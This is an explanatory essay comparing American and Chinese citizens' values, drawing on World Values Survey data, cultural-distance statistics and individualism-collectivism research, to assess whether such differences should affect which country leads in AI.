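# Whether American and Chinese citizens' values differ enough to change the value of an AI future

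## Why might citizens' values matter to an AI future, and what is a difference in values?

The United States and China have the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world, and people in politics and technology argue over whether it matters which of them leads. Much of that argument is about military power, and some is about which country would handle dangerous systems more carefully. Another argument is that Americans and Chinese have different values, and that whichever country leads will build its own values into the technology. If AI systems come to do most of the world's research and production, the leader's choices could last a very long time. Here, an American-led AI future means a long-run future whose course is set mainly by actors in the United States because their country led in advanced AI. A Chinese-led AI future means the same with China leading.

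Company heads and politicians from both American parties appeal to values when they discuss which country will lead in AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that the alternative to AI led by the United States and its allies was AI controlled by nations or movements "that don't share our values", as Fortune (2024) reported. Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, named liberty, open inquiry, free enterprise and equal opportunity as the right values for building the future. This bears on policy, because the same essay warns that slowing American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, told a hearing in May 2025 that the country was trying to win "so that American values prevail", according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other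 US tech leaders testify to Congress*. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that whichever nation wins, "that nation's values are going to be reflected in AI", in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

Others doubt that anyone has shown this. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anybody had written down a justification for that assumption. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG the United States government, and AGI artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.) Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country and did not find it obvious which side to support. Most replies that favoured America pointed to institutions: voters, courts, a free press, and a larger community of people working on AI safety. Only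 a few said much about ordinary people. One of these argued that Americans give to charity, do not want an empire, and created Wikipedia and give it away, and that it would be good if that impulse passed directly from the people into the AI.

A second LessWrong thread, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, shows that people who prefer an American lead disagree about why. One participant reported that they mostly fear a less valuable far future under China. Another had heard the same people give different reasons to different audiences. A third attributed roughly two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to extra risk of AI escaping human control, and three fifths to a worse future if AI stayed under control. A fourth said one of the less sensible motives was a half-conscious wish for one's own nation to come out ahead. Some of the preference may therefore rest on evidence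 and some on patriotism, but the posts don't show how much rests on each.

For citizens' values to be a reason to prefer one country's lead, three claims have to hold:

1. The two peoples' values differ.
2. The difference lasts long enough to affect the long run.
3. Citizens' values shape what the leading country does with AI.

If any of the three claims is false, the argument from citizens' values fails, though other arguments for an American lead could still hold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hardly uses these claims in its own case. Its *2028* (2026) describes a contest to shape the "values, rules, and norms" of a future with AI, but it objects to the Communist Party and expresses respect for the Chinese people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled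 repression and have no voice in their government's actions. If he is right, claim 3 is false for China, and a survey of Chinese citizens would reveal little about a Chinese-led future.

Citizens' values can reach AI by routes other than voting. Engineers and officials grow up among their fellow citizens. Language models learn from what people write, as one reply to Tomás B. said of American writing on rights and progress. If Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone a personal AI agent worked, users' own aims would count directly. But the link between a country and its AI may be looser than Cruz supposes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that hardly any AI systems are wholly American or wholly Chinese. For instance, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a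 Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Ding also compares the fear that Chinese AI will spread authoritarian rule to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, which did not happen in China, Russia or Iran.

### What counts as a value

Values are what people hold to be good or important. They differ from beliefs about facts and from passing opinions on policies, and a people's values differ from the aims of its rulers. People often confuse these in public debate. In a June 2026 post reproduced by Townhall, Cruz spoke of "Chinese values of surveillance, espionage, propaganda, and social control". Those are things a state does, and we can't infer from them alone whether Chinese citizens think them good.

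Support for the death penalty shows how hard it is to tell from one survey answer whether two populations differ in their values, their beliefs about facts or their passing opinions. Suppose 70 percent of one population and 50 percent of another say they favour it (the numbers are invented). The gap could come from a difference in values if more people in the first population hold that a murderer deserves to die, whatever good or harm follows. It could equally come from beliefs about facts. Two people who care only about saving innocent lives will disagree if only one of them thinks executions deter murder, or if only one trusts the courts to convict the right person. The gap could also reflect a passing opinion, and may be gone in a year, if a notorious killing was in the news during the week of the interviews. The law is weak evidence about any of this, since a government may keep executions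 because they are useful to it or because abolishing them would lose it votes.

Two populations can also give the same answer about the death penalty for different reasons, one because it thinks some criminals deserve to die and the other because it thinks executions deter crime. A survey with only that question would show no difference between them. Researchers can learn more by asking why people support the death penalty, for example by asking whether they would still favour it if executions saved no lives, since those who say yes are probably reporting a value.

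The same applies to rulers' aims. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often on AI, asks why Xi Jinping would put people in camps after an AI revolution that left no one able to challenge him. Alexander says Xi interned the Uighurs, a Muslim minority in western China, because he feared a revolt, which he would no longer have to fear. This argument treats repression as a means, and it works only to the extent that Alexander is right about the motive, because a ruler who valued uniformity for its own sake would have no reason to stop.

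### How researchers measure a difference

A comparison of two peoples depends on whom researchers survey. To get a representative sample, they give every adult in the country a known chance of selection, typically by picking districts at random, then households, then a person in each household. The World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981, uses nationally representative samples. Many psychology experiments use students or online volunteers instead. If the Chinese volunteers are young, urban graduates and the American ones are not, a gap between their answers may reflect age, education and city life as well as nationality.

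Then there is the size of the gap. Raw points on a questionnaire mean little by themselves, so researchers often report the standardized difference, *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ typical spread of individuals within the groups

The spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from their own group's average. If Americans average 6.5 on a ten-point scale, Chinese respondents average 5.5, and the standard deviation in both countries is 2, then *d* is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the same one-point gap gives a *d* of 1.

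If each country is represented by a bell curve, the overlap is the area under both curves. When the curves have equal width and their peaks are *d* standard deviations apart, the overlap equals 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The overlap is about 80 percent (2 × 0.401) for *d* = 0.5 and about 62 percent (2 × 0.309) for *d* = 1.

| *d* | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group |
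|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 92% |

So at *d* = 0.5 nationality is a poor guide to what any one person values, but the gap can still change what a group decides. Suppose everybody above a cut-off halfway between the two averages votes yes. About 60 percent of the higher group and 40 percent of the lower group would then vote yes, so two populations that overlap by 80 percent would decide opposite ways. The groups also differ proportionally more at the extremes. If only 2.3 percent of the lower group reach a given level of conviction, 6.7 percent of the higher group reach it at *d* = 0.5, nearly three times as many, and about 16 percent do at *d* = 1. Which figure matters depends on whether majorities, zealots or a handful of leaders make the decisions about AI.

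A statistically significant difference is not necessarily a large one. With simple random samples of 2,000 people in each country, chance alone would usually move *d* by no more than about 0.06 either way, so a survey that large can detect differences too small to have any practical importance.

These comparisons could mislead, because the same answer may not mean the same thing in both countries. One reason is response style, a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way whatever the question is about. Some people tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale and some keep to the middle. If two populations care equally about family, but people in one circle 10 when they feel strongly and people in the other circle 8, their averages will differ although their values do not. One remedy is to word half the questions in reverse, so that habitual agreement cancels out.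 Another is to have people rank values instead of rating each one. But rankings show only priorities, so someone who cares intensely about both freedom and security can give the same ranking as someone who cares little about either.

Measurement invariance is the more general condition, that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Statisticians usually write a person's answer to a question as

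answer = τ + λ × (strength of the value) + noise

Here λ is how steeply answers rise as the value gets stronger, and τ is the expected answer from someone at zero on the value's scale. If λ is the same in both countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether younger people hold the value less strongly than older people in each. To compare averages, they also need τ to be the same. Suppose a Chinese translation makes a statement sound slightly more appealing than the English and raises every Chinese answer by half a point. If the standard deviation of answers is 1, this would produce a *d* of 0.5 even if people in both countries held the value equally strongly.

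Researchers test for this by asking several questions about each value and checking whether the answers to any of them differ between countries in a way the other answers don't predict. The test can miss a response style that raises all of one country's answers by a similar amount, because the answers remain consistent with one another and the shift looks like a real difference in values. If the questions fail the test, the gap in averages can't be taken at face value, and the true gap could be smaller, larger or in the opposite direction.

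### Which differences would last, and by what standard

Even a perfect survey would record only what people value now. Reflective values are the values a person would hold after getting the facts right and thinking for long enough under good conditions, meaning at least freedom from threats, manipulation and exhaustion. Nobody can observe these values directly, but experiments that give people balanced information and time to discuss it offer partial evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's reflection would lead to a single set of values.

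The idea matters here because of claim 2. Suppose Americans and Chinese disagree about the death penalty only because they have different beliefs about deterrence. Better evidence would eventually bring them to agree, and a future that lasts for thousands of years allows plenty of time for that, so it would make little difference which people had been in charge at the start. A disagreement about whether murderers deserve to die could survive any amount of evidence and keep shaping laws for as long as either people, or their successors, had a say. However, even disagreements that evidence would resolve will matter if the leading country makes early choices that nobody can later undo, because those choices will reflect the values its people or rulers hold at that moment, including their mistakes. Reflection can also create disagreement, since two publics may agree today only because they share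 an error or because poverty leaves both of them the same few options.

Even if the difference in values is large and lasting, which country's lead would be better depends on the standard used to judge it. Judged by typical American values, a future shaped by American values will tend to look better, and a Chinese citizen can make the reverse argument equally well. An appeal to "our values" therefore gives someone from a third country, such as Tomás B., no reason to take either side. An impartial standard, such as the wellbeing of everyone the future contains, might favour one country, but someone would have to show that the value in question promotes wellbeing.

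In the replies to Tomás B., one participant expected a Chinese government with AGI to share the proceeds more evenly than an American one, and considered fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than free speech. With that weighting, a greater American attachment to free speech would barely favour the American side. Another participant answered that Xi opposes generous welfare payments, and that American voters could change their country's direction within a few years. Both objections are about facts, not the weighting. A standard that gave substantial weight to both liberty and equality might favour Americans on one and Chinese on the other, and the two differences would then partly cancel.

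## How far apart do values surveys place Americans and Chinese?

The best-known comparison of countries' values is a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the results of the World Values Survey, which they helped lead. The map plots each country as a point on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize physical and economic security, to self-expression values.

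### How researchers build the map

The map places countries by their people's answers to ten questions. Five determine a country's vertical position: how much God matters in people's lives, whether they would rather teach children obedience and religious faith than independence and determination, whether they think abortion can be justified, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether they want more respect for authority. The other five determine its horizontal position: whether people put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government, how happy they are, whether they think homosexuality can be justified, whether they have signed or might sign a petition, and whether they think most people can be trusted.

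Researchers combine the ten answers by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that explain why answers to many questions are correlated. Countries where God matters a great deal also tend to show strong national pride and to oppose abortion, so those answers end up on the same scale. The two scales account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten questions, according to a description of the map from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They also seem to be more than an accident of one survey. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that the scales found in the 1990–1991 data appeared again in the 1995–1998 data, even though the later analysis included 23 more countries. But the 70 percent figure refers to differences between national averages and doesn't measure how much people within each country disagree.

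China is well above the United States on the map, meaning more secular, and well to its left, meaning less self-expressive. In the mid-2000s, the United States scored about −0.8 on the secular scale and 1.8 on self-expression, while China scored about 0.8 and −1.2, with the average country near zero. Americans have become more secular since then, but China is still more secular and less self-expressive. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls countries' relative positions "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s. It adds that populations tend to move toward both secular and self-expression values as they grow richer and better educated.

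China is ahead on one scale of traditional to modern values and the United States is ahead on the other, so we can't say which country's values are more modern overall. The United States is unusually religious for a rich country, and China is among the least religious countries in the survey.

The scales also measure more than values. Happiness is a feeling, and the view that most people can be trusted is a belief about how others behave. Whether someone has signed a petition depends partly on whether petitions are common and safe where they live. So part of the American lead in self-expression may reflect how people feel and what they can do rather than what they value.

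### Answers to particular questions

Single questions are easier to interpret than the map. Wave 7, the latest completed wave, covered 2,596 American adults in April and May 2017 and 3,036 Chinese aged 18 to 70 in July and August 2018, according to *About the Data*, a project page on the two surveys. The Americans answered by phone or online and the Chinese in person, which could widen or narrow some gaps, since people are often more guarded face to face. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than two or three points.

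Americans and Chinese answered some questions in much the same way. Close to 90 percent in each country called family very important in their lives. Majorities in both chose hard work as one of the qualities children should learn at home.

On others they were far apart:

- About 80 percent of Americans said they believed in God, against fewer than 20 percent of Chinese.
- About 60 percent of Americans had signed a petition, against fewer than 10 percent of Chinese.
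- About 70 percent of Chinese said they would not want homosexual neighbours, against fewer than 20 percent of Americans.
- Asked to choose between freedom and security, about 70 percent of Americans chose freedom and over 90 percent of Chinese chose security.
- About 64 percent of Chinese said most people can be trusted, against 37 percent of Americans.

Chinese respondents report more trust than Americans, contrary to the two countries' positions on the map. High trust counts toward self-expression, so China scores as the more self-expressive country on this question. A single score for self-expression hides that difference. Some of the largest gaps are in beliefs or behaviour rather than in values, in the sense used here. Whether God exists is a question of fact, although believers usually draw values from the answer, and the petition question is about behaviour. The choice between freedom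 and security comes closest to a pure question of values, and because respondents rank the two, a habit of giving high ratings can't distort the result. But the Chinese and English words for "security" may bring different dangers to mind, and some Chinese respondents may hold back on political subjects.

*China as Number One?* (Zhong and Inglehart, 2024), a collection of studies built around the 2018 Chinese interviews, compares China with other countries on many of the same subjects, including God, trust, petitions, divorce and homosexuality. Newer figures should come from wave 8 of the World Values Survey. Its fieldwork began in January 2024 and was due to run to 2026, according to *WVS World Values Survey*, a page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. As of May 2026, the survey's list of news included no release of wave 8 data for any country.

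### Cultural distance

A handful of questions can mislead, because whoever picks them can make two countries look alike or unlike. Cultural distance (CFST) avoids some of this by averaging over a large number of questions. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted it from a statistic that biologists use to measure how far two populations differ genetically. Survey questions take the place of positions in the genome, and answers take the place of gene variants. For each question,

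CFST = (*H*T − *H*G) ÷ *H*T

where *H*T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both populations together give different answers, and *H*G is the chance that two people from the same population do. If nationality makes no difference to the answers, the two chances are equal and the distance is 0. If everybody in one country says yes and everybody in the other says no, *H*G is 0 and the distance is 1. The distance between two countries is the average over all the questions.

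Suppose the two countries together split evenly on a yes/no question, so that *H*T is 0.5, with 69.4 percent saying yes in one country and 30.6 percent in the other. Two people from the same country then disagree with probability 2 × 0.694 × 0.306, or 0.425, and the distance is (0.5 − 0.425) ÷ 0.5 = 0.15. On evenly split questions, the gap between the two countries' shares is the square root of the distance, here 0.39, or 39 percentage points.

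Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 survey waves. They left out demographic questions and questions that made sense in only one region. They also merged "very important" with "rather important", and "strongly agree" with "agree", to avoid mistaking differences in how people use answer scales for differences in outlook. This makes the measure conservative, because two publics that favor the same view count as alike even if one favors it much more strongly.

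They put the distance between the United States and China at 0.150, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.146 to 0.155. The table lists this with some of their other results. Its third column converts each distance from the United States into a gap on an evenly split yes/no question.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Equivalent gap (percentage points) | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
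| Canada | 0.026 | 16 | 0.135 |
| Britain | 0.046 | 21 | 0.172 |
| Russia | 0.085 | 29 | 0.089 |
| South Korea | 0.092 | 30 | 0.073 |
| India | 0.093 | 30 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 34 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 35 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | 39 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 43 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 48 | 0.186 |

The paper prints a second formula, which divides the variance between the groups' shares by the total variance. Because of how it calculates the variance between groups, it gives exactly twice the pairwise result for two groups of equal size. The published table of distances doesn't specify a formula, but the pairwise one is more likely, because the paper gives the measure's range as 0 to 1 and the second formula would give 2 for two countries in complete disagreement. If the table did use the second formula, 0.150 would mean about 64 percent against 36 percent, and the ranking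 of countries would stay the same.

China is culturally distant from the United States. Only 14 of the other 78 places in the study are further away, most of them in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. But China isn't much further away than Japan or Norway, both democracies and American allies. Cultural distance alone would therefore make a Norwegian-led future almost as worrying as a Chinese-led one. Anyone who finds the Chinese-led future much more worrying must have a more specific reason, such as concern about particular values or the Chinese government.

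The United States is a fairly ordinary distance from China. China is further from 43 of the other 78 places than it is from the United States, including Britain, France, Sweden, Indonesia and Nigeria. The places closest to China in the study are Vietnam, South Korea and Hong Kong. Other societies with large ethnic Chinese majorities are closer to the United States than mainland China is. Taiwan's distance from the United States is 0.097, Hong Kong's is 0.090 and Singapore's is 0.038, which is smaller than Britain's.

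The average distance doesn't depend heavily on the choice of questions. When the researchers repeatedly dropped half of the questions at random, distances from the United States typically moved by only 0.013 and distances from China by 0.026. A more serious limitation is that the average mixes values with beliefs and behaviour. It also obscures large differences between questions. By the pairwise formula, the wave 7 answers on God give a distance of about 0.4, those on trust about 0.07, and those on the importance of family almost nothing. A future shaped by a few large disagreements could look different from one shaped by many mild ones, even if the average distance were the same. The data behind the average are also more than a decade old.

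### Guessing a person's country from their answers

In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) tested how well a model can predict which country a person comes from. They trained it on part of the wave 6 data and tested it on people outside the training data. They used equal numbers of people from each country, so guessing would be right half the time.

One of their tests comes closer than CFST to measuring values alone. It used ten statements about what matters to a person, such as being creative, being rich, living in safety or following tradition. To reduce the effect of response styles, the researchers adjusted each person's ratings for their own average. The model then correctly distinguished Americans from Chinese 75 percent of the time. It did about as well with Americans and Japanese (73 percent) and better with Japanese and Chinese (82 percent). So on these ten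 values, Japanese and Chinese respondents differed from each other more than either group differed from Americans.

The desire to be rich distinguished Americans from Chinese more than any other value surveyed, and the Chinese rated it higher. Americans gave more weight to creativity and adventure. Once the researchers took the other values into account, doing something for the good of society hardly distinguished the two groups. This matters because concern for others is one of the values most likely to affect how well a powerful country uses AI. But the survey statement doesn't specify whose society, so the answers can't show whether either public would extend that concern to foreigners.

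The models did far better with a much wider set of up to 189 questions. They were right 90 to 99 percent of the time for pairs that included the United States, and 93 to 100 percent for pairs that included China. The Chinese stood out mainly for their answers about religion, and the Americans for having signed petitions.

A computer can identify people's nationality so reliably, even though the average distance is only 0.15, because small differences add up. Suppose two countries split 60–40 and 40–60 on each of 50 unrelated questions. We could guess a person's country correctly only 60 percent of the time from one answer, but about 92 percent of the time from all 50. Yet on any one question, two people from different countries would agree nearly as often as two people from the same country. Societies mostly decide one issue at a time, so for predicting what a country would do, the gaps on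 particular issues matter more than how easy its citizens are to identify.

### Differences within each country

If the pairwise reading is right, a distance of 0.15 means that about 85 percent of the variation in answers is between people within the same country. On a typical evenly split question, two random Americans would give the same answer about 57 percent of the time, and a random American and a random Chinese person would do so about 43 percent of the time.

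Research across many countries also finds that values vary mostly within countries rather than between them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries, with a different measure of values for each dataset. Overall, countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere highly valued autonomy, close relationships and competence. Conformity was the only kind of value on which countries seemed to have distinct shared views. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that response styles could not explain their results.

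How much nationality matters depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated how much of the variation in answers to 243 wave 7 questions was between countries. The share was 31 percent for questions about sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but only 13 percent for the economy and 9 percent for science and technology. It was also low for the qualities people want in children, and very low for the importance of family. Differences between countries did not outweigh differences within them on any question. The figures cover 59 countries, so the American–Chinese gap on any one subject could be larger or smaller than they suggest. But the wave 7 answers above follow a similar pattern, with Americans and Chinese agreeing about family and disagreeing about God and homosexuality.

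Nationality seems to matter least in people's views on how to share out wealth and how far to trust new technology. This is encouraging because governments will have to settle both questions in dealing with AI. But answers to a survey question about the economy may not show what people would want if machines did nearly all the work.

Values also differ between regions. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance of 0.05 between regions of China, 0.09 across the European Union and 0.11 between regions of India. The average between regions of the United States was only 0.01, despite the familiar contrast between the South and the coasts. By this measure, the typical gap between two parts of India is almost three quarters of the gap between the United States and China, yet India has remained one country with one elected government.

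America's deeper divisions are often between people who live in the same region. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) sorted people in each of 81 countries into two groups, using only their answers to about 200 questions. The American groups differed mainly on religious belief, churchgoing and moral questions, and hardly at all on economics. They also placed themselves further apart on the left-right scale than the two groups in any other country studied.

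Averaged across countries, splitting people into two such groups removed 41.5 percent of the disagreement within groups, while splitting them by level of education removed 3 percent and by sex about 1 percent. The 41.5 percent figure isn't comparable with the American–Chinese 0.15, although the two statistics are closely related. The researchers chose the groups to be as different as possible, which produces a large number in any population. Cutting a single bell curve at its middle, for example, puts 64 percent of the variation between the halves, even though there were never two separate groups.

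Political parties allow a fairer comparison, since people choose which one to join. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that Republicans and Democrats were 36 points apart on average across ten political questions, up from 15 points in 1994. The 2017 gap is close to the 39 points that correspond to the distance between the United States and China. But Pew asks about subjects that divide the parties, such as welfare, race and immigration, and some of its questions concern facts or policies more than values. On the full range of subjects in the World Values Survey, Republicans and Democrats would almost certainly be much closer than Americans and Chinese are.

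Chinese opinion is also divided. In *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu analysed a large online survey and found that supporters of authoritarian rule also tended to favour nationalism, state control of the economy and traditional social values. Supporters of democratic institutions tended to favour markets and to be less nationalistic and less traditional. The second outlook was more common in richer provinces and among wealthier, better-educated people. The respondents were volunteers, so the study can show which opinions go together but not how many Chinese people hold them. The links between opinions were fairly loose, so many people held a mixture.

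Americans disagree sharply with each other on the subjects where the two countries differ most. American atheists agree with most Chinese about God, and Americans who disapprove of homosexuality agree with most Chinese about that, but few Americans are in both groups. On those subjects, which Americans hold power could matter as much as whether Americans hold it.

Education also matters to this comparison, because people who build and regulate AI are usually highly educated. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (White and Muthukrishna, 2026) compared more and less educated people in 95 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The more educated people were culturally closer to English-speaking and Western European countries. Education had no clear link with closeness to China, Russia or India, and higher income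 was not linked to the same shift toward the West. If China follows the general pattern, its engineers are closer to American culture than its farmers are.

They aren't necessarily closer to American engineers, though. *Can education change the world?*, a 2018 study of 139,991 people in 96 countries, used the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and found that education widened the difference in values between developed and developing countries. Both findings could be true if education moves people in the same direction everywhere but further in rich countries, leaving graduates of two countries further apart than people who left school early. Only a direct comparison of Chinese and American graduates would show whether this is true of them.

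### Why modest gaps can still matter

The differences can still matter, because two publics that largely overlap can vote opposite ways. If 69 percent of one public and 31 percent of the other support a proposal, a referendum on it would pass in the first country and fail in the second, each by more than two to one. Even a split of 51–49 in one country and 49–51 in the other, a distance of just 0.0004, would give opposite results.

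Most Americans choose freedom over security, while most Chinese choose security. If a vote on mass surveillance depended only on that preference, Americans would probably reject the surveillance and Chinese voters would accept it. On the importance of family, large majorities in both countries would make the same choice.

The outcome also depends heavily on how a country turns opinions into decisions. If a change needed the support of three quarters of voters, it would fail both in the country where 69 percent favour it and in the one where 31 percent do, and both would keep their existing arrangements. If a small committee decided, the average citizen's view might hardly matter, and the outcome would depend on which part of a varied population the members came from.

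## How much more individualist are Americans, and do they think differently?

People who compare American and Chinese values often say that Americans put the individual first and Chinese people put the group first, outlooks that psychologists call individualism and collectivism. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, sorted the questions in 27 questionnaires to find out what researchers meant by the two words. Nearly all the individualism scales had questions about personal independence, and nearly all the collectivism scales had questions about duty to one's own group. A typical individualist statement is "I tend to do my own thing", and a typical collectivist one is that you would help a relative in financial difficulty. Plenty of people would agree with both, so the two outlooks aren't opposites.

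### Why the rankings disagree

The most famous ranking comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who used surveys of IBM employees from 1967 and 1973. His index puts individualism and collectivism at opposite ends of one scale from 0 to 100. The United States scored 91, the highest of any country, and China scored 20.

Those numbers rest on weak evidence. Hofstede counted employees as individualist if they wanted personal time, freedom in how they worked and challenging tasks, and as collectivist if they wanted training, good physical conditions and full use of their skills. As Komisarof and Akaliyski point out in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025), few of these questions have much to do with ties between people. For example, someone may want better lighting just because their office is dark. Mainland China wasn't in the original survey, and Hofstede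 filled such gaps with later studies or experts' estimates.

A newer index puts the gap at 13 points, compared with Hofstede's 71. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues built it from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in *Individualism–collectivism* (2025). A map from the Institute for Futures Studies gives the United States 62 and China 49. Sweden, at 76, is about as far from the United States as China is. Compared with an average of other recent measures in the study's online supplement, Hofstede's scores overstate American individualism by about 41 points and understate China's by about 20.

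But the new index measures something different. It combines answers on six subjects:

- whether children should learn independence and imagination or obedience and religious faith
- how much people feel bound by duties to parents and religion
- whether men and native-born people should come first for jobs and leadership
- whether people trust strangers nearly as much as family
- whom they would accept as neighbours
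- whether homosexuality, abortion, divorce and similar choices can be justified

Much of this measure is about religion and tolerance, which also shape the cultural map, and less of it is about choosing between oneself and one's group. China's low religiosity probably raises its individualism score, while disapproval of homosexuality lowers it. A secular, tolerant person who gave up a career to help a cousin's business could still score as an individualist.

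Researchers also disagree about what individualism looks like in practice. Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's, and colleagues took America's weak welfare state as a sign that Americans are less individualist than Hofstede thought. They reasoned that people who can't rely on the state have to rely on relatives and be loyal to them in return. Many American conservatives would instead say that individualism means low taxes and self-reliance. So even if researchers agreed on a country's individualism score, we couldn't tell from it whether the country would share out the wealth that AI creates.

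Vivian Vignoles, one of the psychologists behind the new index, told Harris (2025, *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*) that people in individualist societies are, if anything, less self-centred on average. But rich countries tend to score as more individualist, and people may find it easier to be generous when they are secure.

### What attitude scales show

Attitude scales are a more direct measure of how people view self and group, because their questions are about independence and duty. Oyserman and colleagues combined 50 studies that compared Americans, and a few Canadians, with people elsewhere. In this table, a positive *d* means the North Americans scored higher.

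| Compared with | Individualism (*d*) | Collectivism (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Americans scored moderately higher than mainland Chinese on individualism and moderately lower on collectivism. If scores follow bell curves, the two populations overlap by about 82 percent on individualism and 74 percent on collectivism, and a randomly chosen American would be more individualist than a randomly chosen mainland Chinese person about 63 percent of the time. Within the United States, African Americans scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on individualism than European Americans, which is two thirds of the gap between Americans and mainland Chinese.

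The Chinese figures come from only four studies of individualism and nine of collectivism, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. Some of that variation comes from the choice of questions. The collectivism gap was 0.98 when the scales included questions about keeping harmony in the group, but only 0.23 when they didn't, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap was also smaller on scales that asked about seeking advice and feeling close to others, which Americans also value. So the difference seems to be mainly in duty and harmony, and Americans may be just as sociable as Chinese people.

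More than 80 percent of the studies used undergraduates. The collectivism gap with China was larger among students (0.74) than among other adults (0.52), even though students everywhere tend to be better off and better educated, which might be expected to hide some of the difference. Most of the other adults were business managers, and neither group is representative of the American or Chinese public.

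People also judge themselves against those around them. A Chinese person who is slightly more independent than the neighbours may answer "very independent", which would hide part of a real national gap. This may be one reason attitude scales often fail to find the expected contrast. *New Collectivism Index Offers Dataset for Exploring Regional Differences and Change Over Time* reports that three meta-analyses found no average difference for East Asia. The index instead uses census figures, such as divorce rates and the share of people living alone. Measuring behaviour avoids translation problems, but people may live alone because they can afford to, whatever they value.

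Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) argued in *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* that a single contrast between independence and interdependence was too crude. They surveyed 2,924 students in 16 countries, then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, and found seven separate ways in which people can be independent or interdependent.

| Part of life | Independent answer | Interdependent answer |
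|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different | Being similar |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-contained | Connected to others |
| Making decisions | Self-directed | Open to influence |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliant | Dependent on others |
| Moving between situations | Consistent | Variable |
| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony |
| Conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others |

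A society can be independent in some of these ways and interdependent in others. Japan and the United States each scored above average on some and below average on others. The last row matters most for how a country might use power, because it concerns whose interests come first. Someone can speak bluntly and make their own decisions while working mainly for other people's benefit.

### Do Americans and Chinese think differently?

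Some psychologists, above all Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan, argue that the two peoples also differ in how they think. Nisbett and his colleagues expected Americans to think more analytically, focusing on an object and its category, and East Asians to think more holistically, focusing on the object's relationships and surroundings.

One test asks people which two of three things belong together, such as a panda, a monkey and a banana. It counts as analytic to pair the panda with the monkey because both are animals, and holistic to pair the monkey with the banana because monkeys eat bananas. In 2004, Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Nisbett found that Chinese students grouped things by relationship more often than European Americans did. Bilingual students from mainland China and Taiwan grouped this way less often when tested in English, though still more often than the Americans,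 so some of the difference depends on the language people are using.

In a 2001 study, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American students short animations of fish swimming among plants and rocks, then asked them to describe what they saw. Both groups mentioned the main fish about equally often, but the Japanese students made over 60 percent more references to the background. They also had more trouble recognizing a fish when it reappeared against a new background. These results may not apply to China, since the attitude scales suggest that Japan is a poor stand-in for it.

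Experiments with Chinese participants have given conflicting results. In 2005, Hannah Faye Chua, Julie Boland and Nisbett tracked the eye movements of about 50 American and Chinese graduate students. The Americans looked sooner and longer at the main object, and the Chinese looked more at the background. Kris Evans and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2009 and found no difference in where the two groups looked or what they remembered.

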